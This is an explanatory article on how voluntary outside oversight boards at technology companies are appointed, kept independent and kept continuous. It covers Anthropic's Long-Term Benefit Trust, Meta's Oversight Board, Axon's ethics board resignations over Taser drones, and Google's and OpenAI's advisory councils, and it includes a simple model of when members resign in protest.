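# Independence and continuity of voluntary oversight boards at technology companies

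## What these boards are and how their seats are filled

Some technology companies voluntarily set up boards of outsiders to oversee their conduct. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors of the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026, trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust to become the Anthropic executive in charge of global affairs. His seat was still empty in late October, when Kahn (2026) reported on the Trust in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

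A voluntary oversight board is a group of non-employees that a company creates by choice to advise on, review or constrain its conduct. This definition excludes staff committees such as Microsoft's AETHER, which advises the company's leadership on AI. Senior managers can disband a staff committee whenever they like.

These boards are voluntary for both the company and the members. No statute requires the company to have one, whereas a listed company must have an audit committee and a drug trial needs approval from an ethics committee. Members usually have a main job elsewhere and can resign when they please. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) surveyed the boards that existed at the time and found no external one that seemed to require full-time work. Members may still be paid, and the paper cites press reports of six-figure pay for the part-time members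 of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### Three forms, by power

The weakest form is the advisory council, which can advise but cannot block or decide anything. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces a group of researchers and clinicians who advise the company on how its products affect mental health, and states that OpenAI remains responsible for its own decisions. OpenAI credits individual members with helping it choose which parental controls to build first and with changing the tone of the messages that parents receive, but this is weak evidence of influence because it is the company's account of its own council. Google planned for its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to have eight members and meet four times a year, but closed it a week after announcing it in 2019.

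Meta has bound itself by contract to carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on whether particular posts stay up or come down. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, but Meta decides whether to adopt them. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could bind its company. They also note that a company that breaks such a commitment faces, at worst, a claim for breach of contract.

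A few bodies have legal power over a company's directors or its releases. The Trust is the clearest case. Its trustees hold Class T stock, a special class that Anthropic's charter created and that carries no economic rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its share offering, this stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Managers, not the trustees, decide whether to release a model, but the trustees choose most of the directors who oversee those managers. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major corporate actions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases, which it can delay or halt.

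Even this power is limited. The same filing gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

A board's power is separate from its members' independence. A member is independent if they can oppose the company without losing their seat, income, access to information or chance of a later job. An adviser with no formal power may therefore be more independent than a trustee who elects directors. Following one seat from a member's appointment to their replacement helps show where independence can be lost.

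### The life of a seat

A new board has no sitting members to choose its members, so the company helps make the first appointments. According to the charter that the Oversight Board (2023) publishes, Meta picked the co-chairs, Meta and the co-chairs together picked everyone else, and a group of trustees made the formal appointments. Anthropic reports that its board of directors chose the Trust's first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews.

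Schuett and colleagues consider a board's first appointments the most important, because a bad choice can cause the whole board to fail. They cite Google's council, where two disputed appointments prompted staff petitions and contributed to its closure. They suggest that a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise will often choose members better than the company's directors would.

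They advise letting the board fill later vacancies itself, since a company that keeps filling seats can gradually change a board's direction. This danger is usually called co-option, meaning that the managers whom the board is meant to check fill its seats or influence how they are filled. The Oversight Board and the Trust both moved away from it, but to different degrees. In 2023 the Oversight Board announced that Meta was withdrawing from selection and that the Board alone would select new members once two appointments already under way were complete. When members resigned, the Board had already been replacing them without Meta's help.

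At the Trust, sitting trustees elect new ones. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Anthropic's first description left out this condition. The three drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are well placed to know the rule but are not neutral about its merits. They present it as accountability to balance the trustees' independence. Anthropic has since confirmed the practice, writing when Richard Fontaine became a trustee that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

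The duty to consult does not give the company a veto, but a candidate whom the chief executive dislikes presumably starts at a disadvantage. The arrangement is also circular, because the trustees elect directors who then have a say in choosing trustees. The written rule does not specify how much weight the company's views should carry, so the trustees decide.

Companies have the most control over appointments when the board is an advisory council. OpenAI assembled its council itself and had already consulted many of the members informally. This is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but it also favours people the company already finds easy to work with.

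Oversight Board members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three terms, or nine years. Co-chairs can hold that office for two terms. Fellow members decide on renewals, and a membership committee drawn from them in rotation reviews each person whose term is ending. In 2023 the committee oversaw the renewal of 17 of the members appointed in 2020, and the Board stated that Meta took no part. The bylaws the Board later adopted keep a membership committee (Oversight Board, 2025).

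Trustees at Anthropic serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues explain as a way to make sure that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. They do not discuss the drawback that annual votes make it riskier for trustees to annoy people than it would be with three-year terms, when a member can go two years without facing a vote. Having fellow trustees vote, rather than managers, reduces this pressure. But Morley and colleagues do not specify whether the duty to consult also covers reappointments. If it does, the chief executive can give an opinion on every trustee every year.

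Members leave when their term runs out, they resign, or someone removes them. Some resignations are personal. Others are protest resignations, in which the member objects, publicly or privately, to something the company did. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned in protest. Schuett and colleagues want removal to require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and they would rule out removal over the substance of a member's decisions.

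The Oversight Board's charter had already adopted much of this. Under the version that Facebook (2019) published before it was renamed Meta, the trustees may remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how that member ruled on content. Meta cannot remove anyone. This protects members, although Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Meta appoints the trustees who hold the removal power. Neither Anthropic's description of the Trust nor its counsel's includes a removal rule. The Trust's trustees may seldom need one, because they serve one-year terms and can decline to re-elect a colleague. An adviser with no fixed term has even less protection, since a company can stop inviting the adviser without having to remove them.

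When Oversight Board co-chair Jamal Greene left in January 2023, the remaining co-chairs appointed Evelyn Aswad to replace him, with the members' support. Aswad later left for personal reasons, and the procedure for replacing her looked more formal. According to Carozza and San Martín's *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, the members selected Khaled Mansour as co-chair and the trustees then appointed him.

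A delay in filling a seat can also change the balance of a board, as it did at Anthropic, where the Trust elects some of the directors. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic noted that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. In May 2026 one of the Trust's appointees resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous work based on the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that the seat was still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. For those months the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, although no one had taken any power or seat from it.

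### Pay, information and the next job

Board members can keep their seats but lose the means to do their work, most obviously if their funding is cut. Meta funds a trust, and under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) that trust funds and solely owns the company that runs the Oversight Board. Members have their contracts with the Board's side of this structure, so a Meta manager who dislikes a ruling cannot cut the pay of the member who wrote it. But the money still comes from Meta, which leaves the Board as a whole more exposed than any one member. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have no shareholding to protect, but that leaves open what, if anything, they earn for the work and who pays them.

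A board's access to information is harder to protect, because nearly all of that information starts inside the company. The trustees have a broad right to request information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as keeping customers' information confidential or avoiding effort that clearly exceeds the benefit. These exceptions look ordinary, but their effect depends on who judges whether a request is unreasonable. Oversight Board members may not disclose confidential information about Meta unless both Meta and the Board have agreed, which also limits what departing members can tell the public. OpenAI promises its advisers regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but its announcement does not include a right to request documents.

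The last pressure on trustees is the prospect of a job at the company. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to the Trust in January, and about seven months later he left it for an executive post at the company. Kahn reports nothing to suggest that the prospect of the post affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. The case shows only that such a move is possible, but that possibility gives a trustee who might like to work for the company a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, whether or not an offer ever comes. Neither Anthropic nor its counsel, in describing the Trust, mentions a waiting period between serving as a trustee and joining the staff.

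### The written rules side by side

The table sets out what each body or its company has put in writing, except that the duty to consult comes from Morley and colleagues, and the Oversight Board's funding source and pay level come from Schuett and colleagues. The table uses only OpenAI's council to represent advisory councils, which is a narrow basis for generalizing. "Not stated" means that the published descriptions don't include the rule, though it may exist elsewhere. As loops observed in October 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party, and the voting agreement could conceivably bind the Trust in its choice of directors.

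| | Oversight Board (Meta) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Expert Council (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Binding rulings on content; advice on policy | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Advice only |
| Seats | 26, a number the Board set in 2023 | 5 | 6 listed members; size not stated |
| First members | Meta and the co-chairs it had picked | Anthropic's board of directors | OpenAI |
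| Later members | The Board, without Meta | The trustees, after consulting directors and chief executive | Not stated |
| Term | 3 years | 1 year | Not stated |
| Longest service | 3 terms (9 years) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Early removal | By the trustees, for breaking the code of conduct; not for content decisions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | From a trust that Meta funds; six figures, by press reports | No financial stake in Anthropic; pay not stated | Not stated |

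The Oversight Board's written rules come closest to the 2023 advice from Schuett and colleagues, partly because that advice drew many of its examples from the board's charter and bylaws. In this early paper, Schuett and colleagues reasoned carefully from a handful of boards and listed options with the effects they expected from each, but they did not test any rule against what happened to boards that had it. The call by loops for Anthropic to publish its two agreements adds a practical condition, which is that outsiders must be able to read a safeguard against removal or influence in order to judge it.

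### Continuity and the exit rate

Even a board of entirely independent members can become less effective if its members keep changing. Continuity is a board's ability to keep its knowledge, working methods and open cases when members change. Much of this does not have to depend on members' memories. Under the Oversight Board's (2024) rulebook, a committee of at least five members chooses cases, and its membership rotates every three months, so members hand over files even when nobody leaves the board. A permanent staff helps members from the assignment of a panel to the publication of a decision, and the trust's company employs that staff, as the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* explains. The board still depends on Meta in one respect, because Meta built the software that stores the case files.

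The Trust has much less of this kind of support. Its counsel mention an administrative trustee in Delaware with narrow legal duties and a right to request resources from Anthropic, but they don't mention any staff of the Trust's own. Because the Trust has five seats, it may lose a fifth of its members' experience each time someone leaves.

Staggered terms end in different years, so only part of a board can change at once. Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms. A Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, starting once most co-founders have gone and their special voting stock has lapsed. By contrast, the 17 Oversight Board members renewed in 2023 all began their second terms on 1 April of that year, so any who serve the full nine years will reach the limit together in the spring of 2029.

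The exit rate lets readers compare how fast members leave boards of different sizes and ages. It is the number of departures in a period divided by the total years served by all members in that period.

As an invented example, a board has five seats and is observed for two years. Three members serve throughout, for a total of six years of service. The fourth leaves after six months, the seat stays empty for another six, and a successor serves the final year, so that seat adds a year and a half. The fifth member leaves after eighteen months and is not replaced, which adds another year and a half. The board has had two departures in nine years of service, an exit rate of 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22 a year. On a board with 26 seats, all filled throughout, the same two departures would give a rate of 2 ÷ 52, or about 0.04.

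Term limits set a long-run minimum for the annual turnover rate. If every member of the Oversight Board served the full nine years, the rate would eventually settle at one in nine, or 0.11. In the board's first years, it would be near zero because no one would have reached the limit yet.

Departure rates are also noisy for small boards. If departures happen at random, two in nine years of service are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an underlying rate of about 0.03 to 0.8 departures per year of service. That range covers both a very stable board and one that loses most of its members every year. The rate also doesn't distinguish scheduled retirements from protest resignations, so it should be reported with the reason for each departure.

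## Why members resign in protest

When a company ignores its oversight board, each member has to decide whether to stay and argue or resign in protest. The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change things from inside. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, which gives them time to push for change. Hirschman argued that voice is more effective when an organisation's leaders know its critics could leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs.

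Hirschman's typical case of exit is a customer who stops buying, which costs the firm money. A board member who resigns mostly withdraws their name, which hurts the company only if other people notice. So members who resign in protest usually combine exit with voice by explaining why they left.

### Comparing staying with leaving

A simple rule captures the choice. A member should stay as long as

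p × V − C > E

Here p is the chance that arguing from inside changes the company's decision, and V is the value of that change. C is the harm to the member's reputation from lending their name to the company. E is the effect of a public exit, in the same units as V.

The table applies the rule to two members, using invented numbers. One sits on an advisory council and the other on a board that can veto the decision. The second member still has to persuade colleagues to use the veto, so p is still well below 1.

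| | Adviser | Member of a board with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision (p) | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Value of the change (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Reputational cost (C) | 5 | 5 |
| Value of staying (p × V − C) | 10 | 55 |
| Effect of a public exit (E) | 8 | 8 |
| Reputational cost at which leaving becomes as good as staying | 7 | 52 |

Both members stay at first. Then a week of bad press for the company raises the harm to their reputations from staying to 10 each. Staying is now worth 5 to the adviser, less than the 8 that resigning would achieve, so the adviser resigns. Staying is still worth 50 to the member with a veto, who would stay even if resigning had five times the effect.

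But considering only one decision overstates the case for leaving. Suppose the adviser expects three more decisions like this one, with the reputational harm back at 5. Each adds 10 to the value of staying, bringing the total to 35, so the adviser stays. Losing one argument is therefore a fairly weak reason to leave.

Learning that the company will not listen in future is a much stronger reason to resign. If p falls to 0.05 and the cost stays at 10, each of the four decisions is worth −5, and the adviser is better off resigning even if nobody notices. Advisers are far more likely to learn this than members with a veto, because a company can ignore advice whenever it likes.

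A threat to resign raises p, the adviser's chance of changing a decision, while the company believes it. Suppose the threat doubles p to 0.30. If the company gives in, the adviser can make the threat again. If the company refuses, the adviser can either leave and lose all influence over the other three decisions, or stay and show that the threat was empty, which returns p to 0.15 at best. Either way, the threat won't work again after one refusal, so members have good reason to save it for something important.

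The effect of a resignation also depends on how many people leave. One adviser's departure may go unnoticed, but it makes the news when most of a board leaves on the same day. Members who would never resign alone may therefore resign together, and those who remain lend their names to a smaller and less credible board.

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the rule cannot predict a particular resignation. It does suggest asking, in real cases, whether members left because they lost an argument or because they learned that the company had stopped listening.

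### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on new policing technology. In its first report, the board described its job as guiding the company, not formally approving products. In MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*, Jeremy Gillula, an early member, said that as far as he knew, the board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything, and its power was "the ability to speak".

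Axon listened to its board for some years. In 2019 it followed the board's advice and announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other results: Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation on licence plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The members had an interest in presenting their service as worthwhile, but at least the decision on face recognition was public.

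In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to build a Taser that police could attach to drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of what followed. Nine former members wrote it with employees of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that had staffed the board, so it gives only one side's account.

The board spent more than a year on the proposal. A subcommittee did the research, talked to Axon's staff and drafted recommendations for the full board to debate. Members agreed to consider only the use they found most persuasive, which was flying the drone when approaching an armed person would endanger an officer. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers in that situation often use guns.

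The board then designed the safest pilot programme it could. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. All but one member wanted police agencies to get approval from legislators first. After settling these conditions, the board voted eight to four in May 2022 against Axon running the pilot.

The four supporters pointed out that police in the United States shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. They thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities. The eight opponents took the possible benefit seriously but doubted that the safeguards would hold in practice. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many do not enforce their own rules on the use of force. Opponents also doubted that Axon could know who would operate the drones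 once it sold them widely.

On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon (2022) announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone as part of a plan to stop mass shootings. The board had never evaluated drones in schools and had not yet had the chance to explain to Axon why it opposed the much narrower police pilot.

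Axon told its ethics board about the Taser-armed drones shortly before announcing them publicly, and the members objected strongly. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, later recalled in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, to consult the board first, as the board's operating principles required.

The members objected again before they resigned. The board publicly called the Taser drone project a dangerous idea that went far beyond what it had reviewed, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Axon announced later that day that it was pausing the work, according to Dastin and Dave (2022), in *Axon halts Taser drone work*. The nine published their joint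 statement the next day. The Policing Project also gave up its staffing role, so the board lost its support staff along with most of its members.

Sources disagree about the size of the board. The resignation statement has nine signatures but does not give the total number of members. The press release that accompanied it, the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gives the number as 13. Dastin and Dave counted 12, as did the nine signatories in their 2023 report. Schuett and colleagues counted 11, which cannot be right if 12 people voted. Twelve is the best-supported figure because it matches both the vote and the members' later account. The count of 13 might include a member who did not vote, but this is a guess.

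If there were 12 members, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the pilot, because only eight had voted against it. That person cannot have left because Axon overruled their advice on the pilot. In their joint statement, the nine objected instead that Axon had rushed ahead despite its commitment to consult them. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They had even specified controls for the pilot in case Axon ran it against their recommendation.

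This fits the rule above fairly well, since breaking a promise to consult the board makes the board less likely to influence later decisions. The members also resigned because the new plan relied on constant camera surveillance in schools, and the board had warned Axon against real-time surveillance for years.

Smith says he wanted to start a public conversation. In Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), he describes the school drone as "an idea, not a product" and acknowledges that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it to move quickly. He told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly out of dismay at the police in Uvalde, who waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He also regretted that members had left before Axon could hear or address their technical questions.

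That last complaint seems inconsistent with the timing, because Axon could have delayed its announcement to hear the questions. Friedman made a similar point when he asked what the emergency was, since Axon's own best estimate was that a working product was a couple of years away.

The timing suggests that the resignations helped cause the pause, and Friedman and colleagues believe they did. Smith mentioned only "feedback", and there had been plenty of it. That week, for example, the digital rights group EFF had urged people to challenge him in an online question session. The board contributed to this pressure too, since EFF cited the board's objections and one of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked at EFF.

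Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. Friedman and colleagues reported that by January 2023 Smith was trying to build public acceptance of them. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon had not shipped a Taser drone to any client by the time of its 2022–2023 annual report.

The nine resignations did not lead to a stronger board. The old board disbanded soon afterward, and in September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon describes the council as independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports were no longer on the site either.

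The board's best-known success, Axon's 2019 refusal to put facial recognition on its body cameras, did not last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that can recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists, the Associated Press reported in Sentinel Colorado. Axon had refused because of the state of the technology at the time, and Smith argues that it has since become much more accurate. Friedman, no longer on the board, objected again and said that Axon should publish its evidence for the improvement.

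Competitors limit what a board can achieve, even when its own company follows its advice. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* describes another company's drones, which schools in three states were due to receive for the academic year beginning in 2026. A member considering how much good it would do to change one company's decision has to take competitors into account.

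### Google's 2019 council

At Google, the pressure came from outside the board and concerned its membership. On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members who would discuss problems such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Two of the appointments were disputed. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected to her views on transgender people and immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and her appointment came less than a year after thousands of Google's employees had protested against its work on drone imaging for the US Air Force.

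Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, announced on 30 March that he would not take up his seat. He wrote that he did not believe the council was "the right forum for me" to work on fairness, rights and inclusion. He did not name James or Gibbens in that message, so calling his decision a protest is an inference, though a reasonable one given the timing.

The larger protest came from Google's staff, 855 of whom had signed a public letter against James's appointment by 1 April, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Biometric Update put the number at more than 2,300 by the time the council closed. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it before it had met, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

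Axon's members had four years to learn how much influence they had before they left. Google's members had no such record to judge by, and their reputations suffered before they had given any advice. Much of the damage came from their association with the other members, because people who join a board lend their names to one another as well as to the company. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Bath and one of the eight members, describes how little thought she gave to this. When Google finally emailed the members each other's names, she was busy and put off looking them up.

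Bryson came under pressure to step down and refused. Common Dreams (2019) quotes her defence of serving alongside James: "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people."

The staff campaign better explains the council's closure than Acquisti's resignation does. It was under way before he left and kept growing afterwards, and Google depends on its employees far more than on a newly appointed adviser. The employees also used voice without exit, objecting while keeping their jobs. They wanted Google to remove James, but it closed the whole council. People who protest about a member of a voluntary board cannot be sure that the company will replace the member and keep the board.

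### OpenAI's well-being council

Members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI had at least as much reason to feel ignored as Axon's. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "Adult Mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead.

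The members argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access them. One member referred to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. If that error rate held for all of them, the system would have classified about 12 million as adults.

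None of the press reports on the dispute mentions a resignation, although an adviser could have left quietly. OpenAI postponed the feature in early March. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

The members stayed and got the outcome they wanted, at least for the time being, but it is much less clear that they caused it. Engadget cites concerns among employees and investors, and difficulty training models that had previously avoided erotic content. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) does list the advisers among those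 who pushed back. OpenAI said in March that it wanted to concentrate on other products, though it also acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems.

The council may have strengthened the position of employees who already had doubts, but its unanimous advice was not enough by itself, since OpenAI kept to its plan for weeks after hearing it. This account relies on second-hand summaries of newspaper reports, some of which used anonymous sources.

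Members of OpenAI's council may have stayed when Axon's left partly because OpenAI briefed them before the launch, even if it had already made up its mind, whereas Axon announced its school drone over its board's objections and without the consultation it had promised. OpenAI also had not yet released the feature, and people with more power than the council were trying to stop it, so the chance of success was higher than the council's advisory role would suggest. By the time the press reported the council's opposition, OpenAI had already postponed the feature, so the members never had to be associated with a product they opposed.

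These explanations are plausible, but none comes from a member. They also show a weakness in the rule, because if all six had resigned in January, it would have been just as easy to say that p had fallen sharply. For a better test, members would have to record what they expected before the company decided.

### Advisers who leave alone

Some protest resignations involve only one person. In March 2024 the Danish psychologist Lotte Rubæk left Meta's group of outside experts on suicide and self-harm. She said publicly that Meta was failing to remove self-harm images from Instagram, and that she no longer believed the experts' advice was making young people safer there. Once an adviser sees almost no chance that her advice will help, as Rubæk did, staying only lends the company her reputation.

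The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian left the advisory board of HireVue, whose software assesses recorded job interviews. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, but it had also faced a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, so the change is weak evidence that one adviser's resignation can influence a company. Resigning in a small group may not help much either. When three members of Twitter's safety council resigned together in 2022, the company disbanded the council within days.

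One member's resignation can still inform outsiders, much as a director's resignation can alert investors. Rubæk told parents and regulators that one of Meta's expert partners thought the partnership was not working, which they could not have learned from Meta's list of those partners.

### The case for staying

Bryson makes the fullest case for staying. Google's council was going to spend a whole day of its first meeting testing the company's draft policy on face recognition. She wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of identifying and reading people, such as by their posture, voice or use of a pen on a tablet. She thought the council could be useful without a veto. "There was never meant to be executive control of Google by the council," she wrote. Its purpose was to bring in people who thought differently from Google and whom the company would never have hired.

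After the closure, Google presumably still had its policy, but no outsiders had tested it. Bryson believed everyone would be less safe as a result, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf critics had attacked the council. She was defending a body she had agreed to join, and her view of its prospects came partly from conversations with Google's staff. She admitted that nobody will ever know what the council would have achieved.

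Hirschman warned that people who stay in order to prevent something worse find it harder to leave as things deteriorate, because there is more to prevent. The rule has the same flaw. A 1% chance of averting a harm of 2,000 makes staying worth 20 before subtracting the downsides, while the adviser in the table got only 15 from a 15% chance of averting a harm of 100. A member who keeps raising their estimate of the harm can therefore justify staying with almost no influence. One way to guard against this is to decide, when joining, which broken promise would be reason enough to leave. Axon's members had such a promise in writing, in the board's operating principles.

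The nine who left Axon's board also said that while on it they had seen "tangible evidence of the difference we were making" and had "an unparalleled view" of what makers of police technology were thinking of building, which let them warn the public and legislators early. They gave up that view when they resigned. All of them had signed non-disclosure agreements covering Axon's future products, so their 2023 report on the drone could discuss only what the company had already made public.

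## Why members leave without a dispute

Nine people have served as trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and five have left. None has publicly given a disagreement with the company as the reason. One wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, one took a government job, two finished their terms and one went to work for Anthropic. A board loses as much knowledge when a member leaves on good terms as when one leaves in protest, but outsiders usually hear much less about the friendly departures.

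### Every trustee since 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed five founding trustees in September 2023. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is still a trustee. The table shows length of service in whole months up to October 2026.

| Trustee | Main job on joining | Joined | Left | Months served | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | 3 | To prevent possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
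| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Sept 2023 | Apr 2024 | 7 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 28 | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 28 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Sept 2023 | Still serving | 37 | |
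| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 16 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | 7 | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | 3 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Oct 2026 | Still serving | 0 | |

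When Cuéllar left, Anthropic said that the Trust would choose a successor "under its normal process". Stubbs joined in October, but by Kahn's count he filled the Trust's other empty seat. Which seat he filled matters little in practice, because Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the seats when it describes the Trust.

Anthropic has given arrivals more prominence than departures. It disclosed the departures of Matheny and Christiano in a short note on its website, and in spring 2024 at least one close observer of the Trust still assumed that Matheny was a member. Bahl and Robinson's departure was disclosed near the end of the announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, and Cuéllar's own departure in the announcement of his new job.

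The nine trustees have served a combined 129 months, or 10.75 years. Five departures in that time give an exit rate of about 0.47 per year of service (5 ÷ 10.75). At that rate, a trustee would stay a little over two years on average.

This rate is lower than the 1 a year that would result if every trustee left after a single one-year term. Tenures varied widely. Bahl and Robinson stayed for 28 months each, while Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left within about seven months. Christiano and Cuéllar left because of new jobs, and Matheny left because of the job he already had.

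If departures happen at random, five in 10.75 years of service give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 1.1 departures per year of service. A trustee would stay for more than six years on average at the lowest rate and about eleven months at the highest. The record is therefore inconsistent with a very stable board but consistent with almost any other level of turnover.

The absence of protest resignations is also weak evidence. Even if protest resignations averaged 0.28 per trustee per year in the long run, or more than one a year on a full board of five, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 10.75 trustee-years of service.

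The stated reasons are also ambiguous. "End of term" could mean that a trustee did not want another year, that the other trustees did not offer one, or that everyone had agreed on the date long before. Bahl and Robinson left in January, but one-year terms starting with the September 2023 announcement would have ended in September, so either their terms started on a different date or they stayed on after one expired.

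On leaving, Bahl praised Anthropic's leaders for taking safety seriously, and Robinson wrote that he was impressed by how well their commitment had endured. These statements are only slight evidence against a serious quarrel, because Anthropic published them in its own announcement and people seldom complain in such announcements.

### The Oversight Board's departures

Meta's Oversight Board has kept its members much longer. It began in May 2020 with 20 members. Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor, left early in 2021 for a post at the US Justice Department. Jamal Greene, a co-chair, left in January 2023, and the board gave no reason. When it announced his replacement, it also said Maina Kiai would step down to focus on other projects. The other 17 founding members stayed for second terms.

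Three of the Oversight Board's 20 founders left in about three years, while four of the Trust's five founders left in 28 months. The Oversight Board's founders left at a rate of about 0.05 per year of service (three departures in roughly 56 years of combined service), and the Trust's founders at about 0.47. If all 25 people had been equally likely to leave, four or more of the seven departures would have been among the five trustees only about once in 80 times, so the difference is probably real.

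Oversight Board members may be less inclined to leave early because they serve longer terms and reportedly earn six figures, so they would give up more. Many members specialize in human rights, journalism or the law of free expression. Demand for those skills did not surge between 2020 and 2023 as demand for AI expertise has since, though governments also recruit lawyers, as Karlan's move shows.

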